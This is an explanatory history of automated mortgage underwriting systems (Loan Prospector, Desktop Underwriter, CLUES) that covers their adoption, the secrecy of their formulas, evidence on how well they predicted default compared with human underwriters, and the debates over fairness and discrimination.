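Around 1997, Fannie Mae changed Desktop Underwriter to apply rules very similar to Loan Prospector's. McDonald and colleagues wrote that year that the system combined rules of thumb with statistics, and that it reduced discrimination by taking subjective reasoning out of the decision. That could be true only of the loans the system accepted, because underwriters still used their judgment on the rest. The Boston researchers had attributed unequal treatment to decisions on flawed files like these.

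### What happened to an application

By the late 1990s, both systems worked in roughly the same way. A lender or broker entered the borrower's income, assets and debts, and details of the loan and the property. The system then retrieved the borrower's record from the credit bureaus' databases, and its model rated the risk. American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System* reported Freddie Mac's 1995 announcement that Loan Prospector would evaluate credit and collateral within 72 hours. A few years later, the president of a Kansas mortgage company was getting answers in four minutes.

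The systems returned a category rather than a score. For most conventional loans (those without government insurance), Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". Desktop Underwriter returned "accept", "refer" or "refer with caution", according to the consumer protection agency's testimony, *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000). A loan officer could therefore see that a loan had not received an "accept", but not how far short it fell.

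The lender could approve an accepted loan after checking the information in it. If the result was "caution" or "refer", an underwriter had to review the file by hand, and the loan might still qualify. Ellen Roche, Freddie Mac's director of corporate relations, stressed in the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* that Loan Prospector "does not deny a mortgage application". For riskier loans, she wrote, the lender had to provide more documents and share some of the risk, or could sell the loan to Freddie Mac for an additional fee.

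Her statement was correct about the software, but lenders were often reluctant to make loans that fell short of Fannie Mae's standards, as HUD (2000) noted when it announced a review of Desktop Underwriter. They rejected many applications for loans that Fannie Mae would not buy, or charged those borrowers much higher rates. A lender could therefore deny a loan after a "refer" even though no program had rejected the application.

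The system also specified which documents the lender had to collect, and its rating of a loan determined how much of the file was checked. Under the old procedure, every borrower had to prove employment with a pay stub or tax form. A Fannie Mae vice president said in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* that the company now accepted a spoken confirmation instead for a fifth to a quarter of its new loans. In October 2000, Freddie Mac (2000) went further and announced that lenders could pay a fee to skip the appraisal and inspection on some loans rated "accept."

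Fannie Mae designed Desktop Underwriter to work with incomplete, unverified and even conflicting data, so that a lender could get a first answer quickly and resubmit the file later. An early accept could therefore rest on figures that nobody had verified. Lenders apparently resubmitted files often. In 1998, they were making more than 30,000 submissions a day, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Offers New Version of DU*, but Fannie Mae expected them to use the system on only a little over two million loans that year. Over 250 working days, 30,000 a day comes to 7.5 million submissions. The daily figure may reflect an unusually busy period, but the gap suggests that many files went through several times.

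### Credit risk and eligibility

For each loan, Desktop Underwriter assessed the risk that the borrower would default and checked whether the loan met Fannie Mae's requirements for the loans it bought, such as the legal limit on loan size. It reported the results as separate credit and eligibility recommendations.

A loan could pass the credit assessment but fail the product requirements, or the reverse. The 1998 version of Desktop Underwriter used a loan limit of $240,000, so Fannie Mae could not buy a $300,000 loan even if the borrower had a perfect credit record and a large down payment. A borrower who wanted $100,000 for a permitted type of property might meet the product requirements but still get a "refer" for credit because of a long history of missed payments.

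General Electric checked the rules on resale with a separate program, Compliance Checker, which compared loans with the guidelines of investors and lenders (Bynum, 1995). Such rules are easier to automate than a judgment of risk because investors write them down and a loan either satisfies them or does not.

Loan Prospector returned what Freddie Mac called a "purchase decision", but from 1996 lenders could also use the system for loans that Freddie Mac did not buy, such as those above the size limit. Some lenders ran every application through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system, whatever they planned to do with the loan, and underwrote by hand those that did not get an "accept". According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the industry could take an accept as a sign that a loan met prime standards. An accept could therefore influence even a bank that planned to keep the loan and bear any loss itself.

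### The secret formulas

Freddie Mac had published its manual guidelines, and an underwriter could add up the worksheet by hand, but it kept Loan Prospector's formula secret. Lenders submitted an application and got an answer without being able to examine the rule that produced it. A rival software company could build a program around the published guidelines, but it could not certify that a loan met Freddie Mac's automated rules. If a loan qualified only under those rules, the lender had to use Loan Prospector to sell it to Freddie Mac.

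The secrecy also changed what loan officers could tell customers. An underwriter who turned down a loan because of a high debt-to-income ratio could point to the guideline and say what savings might offset the ratio. When an automated system returned a "caution", the lender got feedback on improving the application, but not the weights showing how much each change would help. At an FTC forum in July 1999, one prospective buyer described trying to find out how his credit cards affected his credit score. The mortgage professionals he consulted could not answer and seemed to know less about scoring than he did. Consumers at the forum wanted the "black box" opened so they could learn what information counted and who had made the decision.

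Regulation B required lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and a lender could use the four factors that credit bureaus supplied with each score. Those factors explained why a credit score was not higher, but not how an underwriting system had weighed that score against the down payment or the borrower's debts.

The companies had a commercial interest in keeping the details private. People in the industry also feared that consumers who knew too much about scoring would manipulate their records and make the models less accurate. Brokers, who worked on commission, had a similar incentive. But secrecy did little to stop a determined originator, who could change one figure, resubmit the application and see whether the result changed.

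Senator Carol Moseley Braun raised concerns early, asking both companies for written assurances that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a paper published by Harvard's housing research center. Freddie Mac replied in 1996 that its models drew on data from millions of mortgages and would limit subjective, possibly discriminatory judgments. Despite this assurance, borrowers still had no way to check how the system had treated them.

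In January 2000, Fannie Mae's chairman proposed a bill of rights for mortgage consumers that included more disclosure of how the company evaluated applications. William Apgar, who ran the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), welcomed the idea but said that releasing the basic factors "only tells half the story". In HUD's *Statement by FHA Commissioner William Apgar* (2000), he asked for the relative weight of each factor and an explanation of how the factors interacted, and said that underwriters should not defend "secret formulas".

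That year, the companies disclosed the factors they used. On June 7, Freddie Mac published a list of more than 15 that Loan Prospector considered and named the three most important: the borrower's total equity, the type of loan and the credit bureau scores. A day later, Fair Isaac listed the factors in its credit scores. When Fannie Mae removed the credit score from Desktop Underwriter, it promised a brochure explaining every factor the system considered. These included items from the credit history, cash reserves, the debt-to-income ratio, self-employment and the number of borrowers.

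A borrower could now learn that equity mattered more than most other factors, but not whether another $5,000 of equity would change a "caution" to an "accept". Fannie Mae disclosed more to regulators, giving HUD thousands of pages about its underwriting systems and records of nearly 10 million loans it had bought between 1995 and 1999, so that HUD could test the systems for discrimination.

### A slow start and a refinancing boom

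Freddie Mac began a pilot of Loan Prospector with several lenders in early 1994 and released it commercially on February 14, 1995. Nine companies were using it then, including Citicorp Mortgage and several regional lenders, and more than 350 were using it a year later. The table combines Freddie Mac's count of the loans evaluated with the shares of purchases that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan took from the two companies' annual reports.

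| Year | Loans evaluated by Loan Prospector | Share of Freddie Mac's purchases through Loan Prospector | Share of Fannie Mae's purchases through Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 38,248 | – | – |
| 1996 | 203,424 | – | – |
| 1997 | 528,809 | 22% | 9% |
| 1998 | 2.07 million | 36% | 22% |
| 1999 | 3.03 million | 50% | 39% |
| 2000 | 3.80 million | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 7.38 million | 62% | 59% |

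The counts probably leave out repeat submissions of the same loan. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Continue to Break New Ground* reports that Freddie Mac excluded these "rescores" when it announced its 10 millionth loan in early 2001. But the counts rise whenever people take out more mortgages, so the shares measure adoption better. Loan Prospector's volume nearly doubled in 2001, while its share of Freddie Mac's purchases rose by only six percentage points. Volume kept climbing during the next refinancing boom, to 9.5 million loans in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* (2004).

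Adoption was slower than the companies had predicted. In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system, although Freddie Mac had forecast that Loan Prospector would handle half of its purchases by then.

Cost was one reason. In November 1995, a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400. Lenders also had to buy equipment, train staff and connect the system to their own software, which was difficult because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used proprietary data formats. One lender said that after all the fees, Loan Prospector "doesn't appear to net any cost saving". Freddie Mac later estimated that the system reduced closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan. Unless that estimate already accounted for the $400 fee, the fee would have used up most or all of the saving on many loans.

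Early users also saved less time than the advertising suggested. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first users of each system with similar lenders that had not adopted one, using conventional home-purchase applications through 1996. Loan Prospector shortened the average time from application to closing by 3.6 days, and denials came 11 days sooner. Desktop Underwriter shortened the time to closing by 3 days, and denials came 6 days sooner. A computer could rate the risk in minutes, but the appraisal and other paperwork still took time.

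The two companies also refused to accept each other's decisions, so a lender that wanted to compare their offers had to run the loan through both systems and pay both sets of fees. Most lenders chose the system of the company they already sold the most loans to. Fleet Mortgage, for example, which sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae, considered using two systems impractical and started with Desktop Underwriter. Other lenders waited or continued to underwrite by hand.

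Some mortgage executives thought that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would use the software to take business from mortgage banks. The most vocal was Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's vice chairman. Freddie Mac's president replied that the company wanted to "empower rather than compete with customers". Countrywide already had its own system, CLUES, so it needed the new systems less than a small lender did and had more to lose if they became the standard.

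Interest rates fell in 1998, and homeowners rushed to refinance. In earlier booms, lenders had needed to hire large numbers of underwriters. This time, software could handle the extra applications, and lenders didn't add many staff. The number of loans that Loan Prospector evaluated almost quadrupled in a year. Use continued to grow after the boom, as one would expect once lenders had paid for the equipment and learned the system.

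In 1999, Freddie Mac put Loan Prospector on the internet for mortgage brokers and wholesale lenders, which make loans through brokers. A broker could now get an answer while the customer was still in the office. By mid-2002, more than 14,000 lenders and brokers were using the system.

The two companies had expected their systems to underwrite 80 to 85 percent of the loans they bought, but the share settled at around 60 percent. This was partly because they had agreed to buy loans that some large lenders underwrote with other systems. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan therefore think the 60 percent figure understates how common automated underwriting had become.

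### Government-insured loans

Two federal programs backed many of the loans outside ordinary lending. The FHA insured mortgages, especially for buyers with small down payments, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guaranteed loans to veterans. The VA approved Loan Prospector for its loans in 1997. The FHA tested a version adapted to its own rules on about 15,000 applications from 11 lenders, then opened it in March 1998 to every approved FHA lender that used Loan Prospector.

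In HUD's *Cuomo Says FHA Will Use High-Speed Freddie Mac System* (1998), housing secretary Andrew Cuomo announced that the system would evaluate an application in two minutes instead of four weeks, making it "more than 20,000 times faster". That figure overstates the gain for borrowers because it compares the computer's working time with the time a file spent at a lender. According to the same announcement, the lender still needed the appraisal and other documents after the two-minute evaluation, and final approval could come in a week or two. Borrowers could also be spared as many as 25 documents.

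For government loans, the system rated each application "accept" or "refer". HUD told lenders to have a person check referred files for special circumstances, such as a short spell of unemployment or a large medical bill, and for steps the borrower could take to qualify. Cuomo promised "high-speed evaluation of loans, but not high-speed rejections". As at Countrywide five years earlier, the computer could clear a loan quickly, and people would review the applications it didn't clear.

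The FHA program adopted automation later than the conventional market. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that lenders used an automated system to underwrite 29.9 percent of FHA loans in 2000, and that HUD officials expected the share to reach 40 percent in 2001.

### The warning about competition

In *Mortgage Automation Threat*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Feldman (1996) argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could come to dominate underwriting software for reasons unrelated to its quality. Special federal privileges lowered both companies' costs, so they could sell their systems cheaply, drive out competitors and raise prices later.

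Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also offer lenders benefits that no software company could match. Both waived some of the contractual promises they usually required from lenders on loans that their systems had approved, and Fannie Mae added discounts and rebates. Once a lender had built its procedures around one system, changing to another would be expensive. Feldman thought home buyers would be better off with three or five competing firms than with two dominant ones, though he acknowledged that the market would never support hundreds of systems.

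Freddie Mac claimed in July 1996 that Loan Prospector handled 80 percent of the loans underwritten by commercially available services. That market was very small, because most lenders still underwrote by hand and Countrywide's own system did not count. Feldman's prediction about dominance nevertheless proved largely correct. He feared that home buyers would pay more as a result, but the evidence on adoption cannot show whether they did.

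He also worried about the market for the loans. Freddie Mac might accept up to a quarter of the applications that lenders submitted expecting it to reject them. Lenders would then sell it loans that they might have kept or sold elsewhere. Even large lenders with their own software could not entirely avoid the pressure to sell to Freddie Mac. Norwest, one of the biggest, won the right to use a different system for the loans it sold to Freddie Mac, but in exchange it agreed to sell exclusively to Freddie Mac.

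The companies' financial regulator also saw a change in the companies' role. They still set standards for lenders to apply, but they could now evaluate applications directly and collect full data on every application lenders submitted, including those for loans the companies never bought.

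## Did the systems predict default better than underwriters?

In the mid-1990s, Freddie Mac compared its scorecard with human underwriters on the same batch of mortgages. The scorecard was good at identifying loans that would go bad, while the underwriters showed no sign of this ability. Researchers later used the same loans to test Loan Prospector, so much of the direct evidence about mortgages comes from about 1,000 files.

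### One batch of loans, judged twice

Sometime after 1994, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender through its Affordable Gold program. John Straka's *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (2000) describes what followed, and Foote and colleagues retell it. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff found that the loans' risks fell outside the company's guidelines. The company then took a few hours to score 700 of the loans on its one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet. About half were "investment quality", meaning they met Freddie Mac's standards for purchase.

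Underwriters then reviewed all 1,000 loans by hand, which took six months. They also passed about half, but often not the same loans. Freddie Mac now had two sets of ratings and could wait to see which loans went bad.

Over the first three years, loans that had failed on the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that had passed, and fell 30 days behind at nine times the rate. The loans that the underwriters had failed performed almost exactly like the loans they had passed. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings "performed not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The worksheet's late-payment result is probably more reliable than its foreclosure result, because 700 loans produce few foreclosures in three years.

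This result also casts doubt on the early programs that copied underwriters. Foote and colleagues quote William Makuch, who wrote in 1998 that those programs had made underwriting faster and more consistent, but that by 1995 "their accuracy was seriously questioned". The programs' developers had given little thought to whether the underwriters' reasoning was the best available.

### The same loans under Loan Prospector

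Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, rated the batch again with reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. They counted the loans that had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table gives each group's delinquency rate relative to that of the whole batch.

| Who rated the loans | Share accepted | Relative delinquency, accepted loans | Relative delinquency, other loans |
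|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.3% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

A ratio of 1.00 means that a group fell behind as often as the whole batch, and 0.21 means about a fifth as often. The ratios do not give the actual rate, but we can estimate the average rate from a footnote in *Automated Underwriting*, a 2003 follow-up by Freddie Mac staff. According to the footnote, a group with a 50 percent chance of delinquency would have had about 4.8 times the average rate. Dividing 50 percent by 4.8 gives an average of roughly 10 percent, or about 100 seriously late loans in a batch of 1,000.

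The underwriters accepted 516 of every 1,000 loans, and about 54 of those became delinquent, compared with 46 of the 484 they rejected. The 1995 version of the system accepted 448, of which about 9 became delinquent. The 2000 version accepted 873, of which about 61 became delinquent, so it approved far more borrowers than the underwriters did, with a lower delinquency rate.

But the 2000 version also let in many more bad loans than the 1995 version. It accepted 425 more loans per 1,000, with about 52 more delinquencies. The delinquency rate on the net addition was 12 percent, worse than the average for the batch. People at Freddie Mac decided how far down the model's ranking to accept loans. They could have used a more accurate model to accept the same number of loans with fewer losses, but as Gates, Perry and Zorn put it, the company "rapidly expanded accept rates" as the tool improved and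 its own confidence grew.

The loans on which the system and the underwriters disagreed are even more informative:

| | Share of loans, 1995 version | Relative delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 version | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Only the system accepted | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Only the underwriters accepted | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
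| Neither accepted | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Loans that the 1995 version accepted performed equally well whether or not underwriters had approved them. Among the loans it did not accept, those that underwriters had approved did slightly worse than those they had rejected, but the difference was not statistically significant. So for this batch, the underwriters' opinion added no useful information once the system's rating was known.

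Loan Prospector sent its "caution" loans to underwriters, who were supposed to find the good ones among them. The underwriters in this comparison could not do that, but they had worked without the system's rating. An underwriter who knows that a loan has received a "caution", and why, might judge it better.

### How much one batch can prove

Freddie Mac, which employed Gates and Zorn, had an interest in the result because it was promoting Loan Prospector. The worksheet and Loan Prospector results don't independently confirm each other, since both use the same loans and the same underwriters' ratings. The loans came from one lender and one program, and Freddie Mac reviewed them because something already looked wrong.

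A more serious problem is that the lender had already approved every loan in the batch. A reviewer who looked for high debts would find them mainly in files where the first underwriter had seen some offsetting strength, so the usual warning signs would have been much less useful for predicting default. The worksheet relied heavily on credit scores, which the lender's underwriters had probably not used when it made the loans in 1993 and 1994. The comparison shows how well underwriters judged approved loans on a second look, but not how many bad applications the first underwriters had turned away.

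The reviewers were deciding whether each loan met Freddie Mac's standards, which may not be the same as predicting whether it would default. Those standards gave weight to the debt-to-income ratio, which was a weak predictor of default. Part of the failure may therefore have come from the standards rather than from the reviewers' judgment.

Chance is a smaller concern. The batch had about 100 delinquencies, so by a rough calculation, the loans the underwriters accepted could really have been up to about 15 percent less likely than average to go bad without the results showing it. A reduction anywhere close to the 79 percent that the 1995 version achieved would have shown up.

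Unlike the underwriters, the developers of the 2000 version could study how loans from the mid-1990s had turned out, and they may even have used loans from this batch. The result for the 1995 version is therefore the fairer test, provided that the later reconstruction was accurate.

In both versions, the American economy also grew for almost the whole period and house prices rose nationally, so the test could not show how well either method would rank loans when prices fell.

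Evidence from other kinds of lending also favored scoring, but it too came from a company that sold scoring systems. In the St. Louis Fed booklet, Peter McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, wrote that scoring consistently improved on judgment by 20 to 30 percent, through either fewer delinquencies or more approvals. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, objected that one of the company's main studies used unnamed lenders and an unspecified type of installment loan. He added that the comparison between scoring and judgment came from a separate study of lenders that wanted to replace their judgmental systems, so their underwriting may have been unusually poor.

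MGIC, the largest private mortgage insurer, partly blamed the systems for rising delinquencies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Underwriting Blamed for Weakening Credit Performance, Called Intrusive*. That complaint is compatible with Freddie Mac's results, because even if a system ranks loans better than people do, an insurer can end up with more bad loans if the company that runs the system chooses to accept more risk.

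These problems could not easily produce such a large gap. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the systems ranked risk better than underwriters did, but not the broader claim that underwriters were no better than chance at their ordinary work.

### The argument over fairness

Freddie Mac had assured Senator Carol Moseley Braun that automated underwriting would be more accurate and rely less on subjective judgment. The company later sent her figures on loans it had bought in 1994. According to American Banker's *Freddie: Study Indicates Underwriting's Unbiased*, black borrowers with the highest-risk rating lost their homes to foreclosure 14 times as often as black borrowers with a low-risk rating. The ratio was more than 18 for Hispanic borrowers and 10 for white borrowers.

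These figures are good evidence that the ratings helped predict default within each group. But they do not show whether black and white borrowers with the same rating defaulted equally often, or how many in each group received an "accept". They also do not compare the ratings with underwriters' judgments.

The 2003 paper made a similar case about income, using loans that borrowers took out in 1996 and 1997. Its authors divided the loans into tenths by their Loan Prospector score and compared the shares that fell at least 90 days behind by the end of 2002:

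| Borrowers | Riskiest tenth | Safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and moderate-income households | 17.9% | 0.16% |
| Other households | 15.1% | 0.03% |

The paper concluded that the system predicted default accurately, "especially" for lower-income households and neighborhoods. The system separated risks very well, but the figures don't support "especially". Among lower-income households, the riskiest tenth had about 110 times the delinquency rate of the safest tenth, compared with about 500 times among the others. The rates in the safest tenths are so low that a few loans could change these multiples a lot. The paper also used the 2002 version of the score, so its developers could have known the outcomes of many of these loans.

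Freddie Mac also argued that a more accurate model could raise approval rates because it allows "a more lenient risk standard" without raising overall risk. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study: Freddie's AU System is More Fair than MU* quotes this argument from a report that the Freddie Mac Foundation sponsored. A lender that can identify the worst loans more reliably can accept more of the rest.

Gates, Perry and Zorn found that Loan Prospector predicted default better than underwriters did, for both minority and other families. They also found that accept rates had risen with each improvement to the system, particularly for minority families. The 2003 paper repeats this finding but gives figures only by income. When run on applications from 2002, the 1995 version of the system accepted about 52 percent of low- and moderate-income households. The 2002 version accepted 83 percent of them and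 90 percent of other households.

The applications were the same, so the increase came entirely from changes to the system, including Freddie Mac's greater willingness to take risk. The increase does not show how many of these households an underwriter would have approved. The authors also found that lenders approved more applications in lower-income neighborhoods where they used Loan Prospector more, but said they could not tell which caused the other. Lenders may have used the system more where they expected to approve people.

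Acceptance rates can also rise overall while still differing between groups. McCorkell conceded that scoring rejected some minorities more often than whites but called this "the wrong question", since income and property were unequally distributed. He thought a score was fair if it measured risk consistently. Fair Isaac had compared ZIP codes where most residents were black or Hispanic with other ZIP codes, and found that people with the same score posed very similar risks. Where there was a difference, borrowers in the minority areas were slightly riskier than their scores suggested.

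Bradford thought this standard ignored the people whom a cutoff turned away by mistake. He gave a deliberately extreme example of 100,000 applicants, of whom 3,000 would default. All 3,000 score below 620, but so do 27,000 people who would repay. These 30,000 people include all 10,000 minority applicants and 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants. A lender that uses 620 as its cutoff rejects 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, or 90 percent of all minority applicants, and 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid, or 20 percent of all white applicants.

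In this example the score is equally accurate for both groups by McCorkell's standard, because 10 percent of the low scorers in each group default. The disagreement is therefore about values as well as facts. Bradford asked whether the law should allow a cutoff with such unequal effects unless most of the people below it were likely to default. Ellen Roche of Freddie Mac replied that an arbitrary standard might force lenders back to manual underwriting, which was slower and more subjective.

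Later research also found a factual problem with the claim of equal accuracy. Suppose half of a group of borrowers have a 2 percent risk of default and the other half have an 18 percent risk. A score can distinguish the two halves if their credit records are long, but if the records are short, it may assign everyone a 10 percent risk. That prediction is correct on average, but it makes the safer borrowers look five times as risky as they are.

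Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores were less precise for groups that lenders had historically underserved. They attributed this mainly to the limited information in these borrowers' credit reports rather than the formula's design. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better formulas. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. Both studies concern credit scores, which were only one of the factors Loan Prospector considered.

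Relying on human discretion to correct scoring's flaws was risky. In 1999, the Justice Department settled a case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank that used credit scores but let its lending officers override them freely. A lawyer for the American Bankers Association wrote that the violations came from ignoring the scores, not from the scoring model. Supporters of scoring said it would free underwriters to spend time on difficult files, but Bradford expected busy lenders to send people with low scores to more expensive loans instead of checking whether their credit records were correct.

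Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the 2002 study could affect new class actions against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and believed the study was the first published work to reveal the demographics of borrowers in an automated system. HUD had begun reviewing the systems for discrimination in 2000. Many years later, it said its reviews had led it to ask both companies to change their underwriting criteria. It would not disclose the changes, according to Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021).

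The results on access remain mixed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that the race-blind systems were still less likely to approve minority applicants than white applicants. In *Algorithms for All* (Perry and Martin, 2023), a paper for Harvard's housing center, Vanessa Perry was still asking whether digital technology had expanded access to homeownership, two decades after she co-wrote the 2002 study.

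### A randomized test in car lending

A fairer test would give underwriters and software similar new applications at the same time. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a lender that did this with car loans. The lender, one of the ten largest in that market, introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships resulted in about 140,000 loans.

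The automated loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the loans that people underwrote, and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8 percent. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the loans that people underwrote defaulted, so this lending was much riskier than ordinary mortgage lending. The reduction in default was modest, and much smaller than the gap in Freddie Mac's batch.

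Part of the higher profit may have come from pricing, because the system charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The researchers could also observe defaults only on loans the company made, and a different price can attract different borrowers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of approving and pricing loans, rather than two predictions about the same people.

Some of the difference came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender competed with others for each loan, and its rules required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. Underwriters could win business by offering a better price just below that limit, and they made riskier loans there at lower interest rates. After three years, the system's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points (38 percent) lower than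 the underwriters' loans.

In the version they published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues report that underwriters and the automated system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the system's performance stayed fairly steady. Many mortgage lenders had assumed the opposite when they automated the easy approvals and left the difficult files to underwriters.

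Still, the result may not carry over to mortgages. Indarte (2021) raised the question of external validity in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*. A mortgage underwriter has more documents and more time, and often doesn't compete for the customer. The experiment also compared full automation with people working without a system's advice. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Costello and coauthors in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations.

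### Better prediction and responsibility

Underwriters who often overrule a system that ranks risk better than they do will probably make the lender's results worse, which is a good reason not to blame someone for following an "accept" on a loan that later fails. By the estimate above, about 7 percent of the loans that the 2000 version accepted went seriously late, so a failure does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

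This argument applies only to judging risk. Freddie Mac's tests compared ratings of files and did not establish whether the incomes in those files were true. A more accurate model does not excuse an originator who enters a false income or an employee who was supposed to check it and didn't. People also still choose the cutoff. Freddie Mac's managers took on more risk when they raised the share of a batch it accepted from 45 percent to 87 percent, and lenders' underwriters had no part in that decision.

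Better prediction makes losses easier to estimate, but the parties still have to agree on how to divide them. A contract can make a lender cover a loss even if nobody there misjudged the borrower, for example because the lender is best placed to check the documents.

Freddie Mac's researchers wrote in a footnote to the 2003 paper that lenders could still turn down a loan rated "accept" or make one rated "caution". But their evidence gave lenders a strong reason to follow the ratings. Although lenders made the final decision, some borrowers' lawyers argued that Freddie Mac had legal duties too. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Freddie Sued Over AU System* describes a class action alleging that the company broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act by failing to notify borrowers of "adverse action", the legal term for an unfavorable credit decision, after Loan Prospector had evaluated their applications.

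## What work was left to loan officers and underwriters?

Between 1995 and 2007, lenders used software to rate the risk of a growing share of loans and kept people for the tasks before and after the rating. Loan officers and brokers found the borrowers, entered the figures, gathered the documents the system required and recommended a type of loan. Underwriters checked the documents and judged the applications that the software did not rate "accept". More of the process now depended on people who were paid when a loan closed.

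### Which part of underwriting a computer could do

In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) used mortgage underwriting as an example of work that computers had taken over. Twenty years earlier, they wrote, a person could make a good living accepting and rejecting loan applications, but "that work is now almost entirely computerized".

In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, Levy and Murnane (2005) argue that a computer can replace a person at a task if the information is in a form the computer can use and someone can express the processing as rules. These rules can be deductive or inductive. An airport kiosk that looks for a credit card number among the day's reservations follows a deductive rule, which comes from the logic of the task. Desktop Underwriter used an inductive rule, which statisticians estimate from past cases.

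Fannie Mae's statisticians took a large sample of mortgages and estimated how well 14 items on the application predicted default in the first four years. They used a logit model, a relative of linear regression that always gives a probability between 0 and 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>14</sub>x<sub>14</sub>

Here p is the probability of default, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Suppose a weakness in the application adds 0.7 to the right-hand side, which roughly doubles the odds. This raises a 2 percent risk of default to about 4 percent and a 20 percent risk to about 33 percent, so the same weakness adds more percentage points when the application is already risky.

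When developers at Countrywide and General Electric questioned underwriters, they met a problem that Levy and Murnane describe by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." The statisticians avoided this problem because they needed only records of which loans had failed. No such records existed for rejected applicants, so the sample left them out. Levy and Murnane acknowledge the omission and say it seems to make little difference in practice, but they cite no test.

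By 2004, the way lenders rated the risk of an ordinary loan could fairly be described as "almost entirely computerized." The underwriter's job as a whole was less so, because some relevant information never reached the computer.

### What the software could not see

Michael Larkin, who had worked in the industry since about 1990, mostly as an underwriter, described the change in National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Technology … Taking the Red Pill* (2013). Before the automated systems, he took 30 to 45 minutes to go through a manila folder and reach a decision or a list of further requirements. When he first tried Desktop Underwriter, he thought it was amazing, then wondered whether he still had a job. Lenders laid off underwriters because they no longer needed as many.

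The underwriters who stayed could notice mismatched signatures in a file or whiteout on a pay stub. Desktop Underwriter couldn't detect these problems because it received the borrower's income as a number, without the paper documents. Larkin, who gives these examples, was writing from memory and worked in risk management, so he had reason to stress the value of experienced underwriters. But his examples follow directly from how the system got its data.

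Much of this checking consisted of "clearing conditions". A condition is something the lender must have before it can close the loan, such as a recent pay stub. For example, the household from the first section earns $4,000 a month and would pay $1,340 a month on its debts, including the new mortgage. The system accepts the loan and lists a pay stub among the conditions. If the pay stub shows only $3,600, the debt-to-income ratio is 37.2 percent instead of 33.5 percent, and someone has to correct the figure and run the application again. The underwriter has to notice the difference, but the system decides, at least at first, whether 37.2 percent is acceptable.

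Underwriters also kept the loans the trade called "story" loans, which came from applicants with unusual credit histories or sources of income. Automation changed which loans fell into this group. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 house. The payments would take about $710 a month, nearly 45 percent of her income. Many lenders would have refused her, but with automated underwriting she was approved in three days.

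So underwriters lost some of the flawed applications as well as the spotless ones. They were left with fewer, harder files, and Freddie Mac's tests had given little reason to think that people were good at predicting which of those loans would fail.

### How Countrywide extended its system to brokers

BankTech's *Countrywide Extends Its Automated Underwriting System*, based mostly on an interview with Scott Berry, Countrywide's executive vice president of artificial intelligence, describes how the company gave outsiders access to its underwriting program, CLUES. Countrywide had used CLUES in its own branches since 1993. It opened the system in late 2002 and 2003 to its correspondents, which made loans and sold them to Countrywide, and in 2003 to its wholesale business, which took loans from brokers. By 2004, more than 100,000 outside originators could use it through a website.

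Berry said that underwriters had taken up to a week to give an answer, and that the system now gave one within 30 seconds. Most of that week must have been waiting time, since an underwriter needed less than an hour to review a file. The wait mattered a great deal to brokers because customers could go elsewhere in the meantime. Berry wanted to bring the decision "closer to the point of sale", so that it came while the broker was still sitting with the borrower.

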